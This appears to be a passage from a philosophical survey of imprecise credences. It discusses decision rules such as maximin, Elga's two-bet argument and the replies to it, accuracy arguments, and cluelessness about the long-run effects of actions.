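- *Maximin*, the economists' rule of comparing lowest expectations, requires you to take the $45, because the lowest value of each ticket is $30.

The first two of these rules extend the liberal rule, and maximin extends the conservative one.

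White's complaint about repeated bets is forceful because of the conservative rule. Suppose you can bet on heads in the coin game, to win $11 or lose $10. Before you see the coin, the bet's expected value is 50 cents according to every member. After you see it, the expected value is 21r − 10 dollars according to a member that assigns heads probability r, which can be anything from −$5.80 to $6.80. The conservative rule now has you refuse the bet. If you play a thousand games, each with a different proposition, and refuse every time, you give up a foreseeable profit of about $500.

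You would also pay up to 50 cents not to see the coin, because seeing it will make you turn down a bet that is worth 50 cents to you now. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, someone who maximises expected value should never turn down free information. Pedersen and Wheeler mention this as the principle that dilation seems to threaten. The liberal rule avoids the complaint in one sense, since it permits you to accept every bet, but it also permits you to refuse them all.

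### Elga's two bets

Elga turned this kind of permission into a general argument against spreads. Let H be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. You will get two offers, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know about both offers in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion about rain will not change between them. You gain $5 whatever the weather if you accept both bets, and nothing if you refuse both. Elga claims that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

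| Probability of H | Value of bet A | Value of bet B | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 0.8 | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

With a sharp credence, you accept bet A if your credence in H is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so you accept at least one. If your credence is instead spread from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a negative expected value on some credences in that range. The liberal rule therefore lets you refuse A and then refuse B. The conservative rule requires you to refuse both if you evaluate each bet separately.

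You could avoid this by betting as if your credence were the midpoint of your spread, here 0.45. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga points out that if your evidence is too thin to support a credence of 0.45, it would be equally odd for it to support a price of $45.

Elga also considers three ways of linking the two decisions, which would let you refuse either bet but not both.

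Refusing bet A might narrow your spread for H, say to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that you then want bet B. But by the same reasoning, wearing a rain poncho would make you confident of rain, although your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Another possibility is that in refusing A you form a plan to accept B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers B, the money at stake is the same whether she has refused A or was never offered it, so she has no reason to treat the two situations differently. For the same reason, Elga rejects the proposal that each refusal is rational but refusing both is not.

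Levi accepted that you may refuse both bets, since nothing obliges you to use the same member of your credal set for both decisions. Elga can reply only by asking us to imagine someone who turns down a sure $5 and to agree that this is a mistake.

### Looking ahead

Chandler's main reply is that Elga evaluates each bet as if the other did not exist. You know that bet B is coming, so the value of accepting A depends on what you will do next. Chandler adds some conditions that Elga leaves out: you know your own opinions, and you are sure that they will not change, that you will remember your first choice, and that your second choice will be rational.

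Under these conditions, maximin no longer lets you refuse both bets. Suppose again that your spread runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If you have accepted A, you will accept B too, because both together give you a sure $5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If you have refused A, you will refuse B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50, and you will get nothing. You can foresee all this, so you accept A and then B. Chandler proves that you will not refuse both bets, whatever your spread. For example, if its lowest value is above 0.4, you will accept B even if you have refused A.

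The liberal rule still permits you to refuse both bets. In Chandler's example, one member assigns H probability 1 and another assigns it probability 0. Suppose that, according to both, you are equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever you do about A. According to the first, accepting A leads to either $5 or −$10, for an average of −$2.50, while refusing A leads to $15 or nothing, for an average of $7.50. So you may refuse A. You may then refuse B because of the second member.

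Chandler does not think this settles whether refusing both is irrational. You should not choose an option if another would be better whatever happens, but Elga's person never has to choose between "both" and "neither". They choose whether to take A, and later whether to take B. Pedersen and Wheeler similarly object that Elga treats choosing step by step as choosing a whole plan at once. The two are equivalent for people with sharp credences but not for people with spreads.

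Under maximin, you would pay not to see the coin, a drawback that Carr (2019) also mentions in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. So a defender of representors can avoid refusing both of Elga's bets by adopting a rule under which ignorance is sometimes better, or can keep a more permissive rule and accept that it allows both refusals.

Moss takes the second course and tries to defend it by comparing someone with a spread who has to act to someone in a moral dilemma, who sees reasons for two incompatible answers and identifies with one of them. You might refuse bet A because you side with the members that expect rain, then have a change of heart and refuse bet B because you now side with the others. People change their minds about moral questions in this way without learning anything new, and we don't always call them irrational. Elga rules out any change of mind about rain,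 and in Moss's story your spread stays the same, but the credence you act on changes. If that credence has to stay fixed too, you act like someone with a sharp credence and accept at least one bet.

This explains how refusing both offers could be sensible. But they come seconds apart, and changing one's mind that quickly, when it means losing $5, looks more like carelessness than a dilemma.

### Is a spread ever more accurate?

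Even if spreads cause no trouble in choice, anyone who requires them has to say what makes them better. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) asks whether they could be better because they are more accurate. The question applies most naturally to Joyce, who holds that the rules of evidence matter only as a way of getting close to the truth.

Schoenfield's example is a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. On Joyce's view, you should have a spread of credences from 0.05 to 0.95 for heads, and therefore for tails as well. Both this spread and a credence of 1/2 in each outcome treat heads and tails alike, so the accuracy of either state shouldn't depend on how the coin lands. If the spread were more accurate than 1/2 when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and 1/2 would be the worse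 choice either way. But 1/2 is the credence you should have when you know that a coin is fair. So the spread is never more accurate than 1/2, and a concern for accuracy cannot require it.

Another version of the argument covers spreads that are not centred on 1/2, provided that accuracy can be measured in numbers. As your credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads rises smoothly from the lowest score to the highest. So if the coin lands heads, any spread must be exactly as accurate as some sharp credence, say 0.4. If the spread were more accurate than that credence when the coin landed tails, it would have an overall advantage in accuracy, since the two are equally accurate for heads. If it were less accurate, the sharp credence would have the advantage. Defenders of spreads think that each of the two states is the right response to some evidence, so they can't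 accept that either has this advantage over the other. The two must therefore be equally accurate for tails as well, which means that every spread is exactly as accurate as some sharp credence, however the coin lands.

If 1/2 is never more accurate than a wide spread, accuracy can't require a credence of 1/2 even for a coin you know to be fair. Schoenfield concludes that people who base everything on accuracy and want to keep the chance rule should deny that spreads are permissible in these cases.

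All this assumes that only accuracy matters. White objected to a credence of 0.327 because the evidence did not support it, and a defender of spreads can make the same objection to a credence of 1/2 for the unknown coin, without claiming that 1/2 is less accurate. That reply is hard for Joyce to accept, but much easier for Levi or Kaplan. Schoenfield does not conclude that we must have an exact credence in everything. It may be indeterminate which attitude we have or ought to have, which is different from having a definite attitude that a set of credences describes.

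### Doubt about which credence is right

Carr offers a way to respect thin evidence with sharp credences. If it is arbitrary to set a spread's upper limit at 0.8 rather than 0.80001, a natural repair is to let the limit fade out by giving some members of the representor more weight than others. These weights are supposed to show how well each probability function fits your evidence. But you already have opinions about which credences your evidence supports, so Carr argues that the weights can be your credences in propositions of the form "this is the rational credence to have".

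The set is then unnecessary. You have one credence in rain and are unsure whether it is rational. When you bet, you use your credence in rain, not your credence that it is rational.

Joyce objects that a flat distribution over an unknown coin's bias commits you to oddly exact comparisons. It makes fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses very slightly more probable than rolling a one on a fair die, and Joyce asks whether you know enough to call it a mistake to bet $100 on the die instead. Carr answers that you don't, because the mistake would be departing from the credences your evidence supports, and you are unsure what those are.

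The person Carr describes chooses sensibly in the cases that cause problems for representors. A small bonus on one of two evenly matched tickets settles the choice between them, and someone with a credence of 0.45 in rain takes both of Elga's bets. Something like dilation still happens in the coin game, but it affects your opinion about which credence is rational. Before the toss, you are sure that 1/2 is the rational credence in heads. Once you have seen "p", you are as unsure of the rational credence in heads as you were of the rational credence in p. Your own credence in heads is still a single number, so you can still bet.

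The proposal does not specify which credence to hold. Carr says that it shouldn't, because when evidence is murky you ought to withhold judgement about which credence is rational. You then have to hold, and bet on, a credence that you cannot defend against nearby ones. People who wanted spreads to avoid this will not feel that Carr has answered them.

### The distant effects of ordinary acts

The dispute has practical consequences when the stakes are large and the evidence is thin. Helping a stranger across the road delays both of you, and other people in turn, by a few seconds. That can change when people meet and conceive children, and so who lives in the centuries to come. Together, these effects may be far larger than the good you do the stranger, and nobody can foresee whether they will be good or bad overall.

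Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that exactly one of "help" and "don't help" will lead through a long chain of accidents to a disaster that costs 1,000,000 units of value, and that helping also does 10 units of good now. Let q be the probability that the disaster would follow from not helping. The expected value of helping exceeds that of not helping by

10 + 1,000,000 × (2q − 1).

If q is exactly 1/2 in every member of your representor, the distant effects cancel in expectation and the 10 units decide in favor of helping. If the representor is only symmetric, with q running from 0.49 to 0.51, the expected advantage of helping ranges from −19,990 to 20,010. Helping is then better according to some members and worse according to others, and this would still be true if the benefit were a thousand times larger. So a symmetric set does not let you ignore the distant future. The 10 units play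 the same role as the small bonus in the earlier test, except that here they are the only good you can foresee.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that we can set the distant effects aside in cases like this one, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness. For any chain of accidents leading from helping to a disaster, there is a matching chain leading from not helping to a disaster, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Greaves therefore thinks that some restricted principle of indifference must be right here, despite the problems with cubes and chords.

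Someone who follows Walley will ask whether we have evidence that the possibilities are symmetric, or only evidence that favors neither one. In the case of the stranger, there is some reason to think we have evidence of symmetry. We know roughly how a few seconds' delay affects who is born, and it seems to randomize the outcome much as a random draw from paired coins does. If we were merely ignorant of the direction of the effect, a spread of credences around 1/2 would fit our ignorance as well as a credence of exactly 1/2.

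In complex cluelessness, by contrast, we have some reasons to think that one act's distant effects will be much better than another's, other reasons to think that they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, giving money to prevent malaria deaths saves children's lives, but it may also affect population size, economic growth and politics in ways that could be good or bad for a very long time. The reasons on each side are not symmetrical, so they do not cancel by symmetry.

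In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen applies the rule of maximality to charity. If the distant effects of a gift matter most and our credences about them are highly imprecise, some credence functions in the set may favour a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria, while others favour one that grants the wishes of sick children. Neither gift is then better according to every function, so maximality permits either. Mogensen sees a conflict between this result and the confidence with which many people rank charities by how much good they do.

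The result depends on the rule. Maximin ranks helping the stranger first even with the spread from 0.49 to 0.51. The lowest expected value is 10 − 510,000 for helping and −510,000 for not helping. Because this spread is symmetric, the two worst cases differ only by the 10 units in favour of helping. But if the spread ran from 0.40 to 0.55, the lowest values would be −599,990 for helping and −550,000 for not helping, so maximin would rank leaving the stranger at the kerb first. In complex cases, where nothing makes the spread symmetric, the answer depends on exactly where the spread ends, and exact endpoints are the hardest feature of spreads to defend.

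Carr's approach always gives a verdict. With a sharp credence of 0.5001 that the disaster would follow from not helping, you should help, by a margin of 210 units. With a credence of 0.4999, you should not, by a margin of 190. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a 2025 defence of indeterminate beliefs, objects to relying on a best guess here. If your evidence doesn't favour one of these credences over the other, it doesn't favour either act, and it is more honest to leave the comparison open. Someone who finds that paralysing can reply that you will either help the stranger or not, and a rule that permits both gives you no advice. DiGiovanni's side can accept that, because if we have no idea which act is better in the long run, a theory that always picked one would imply knowledge we don't have.
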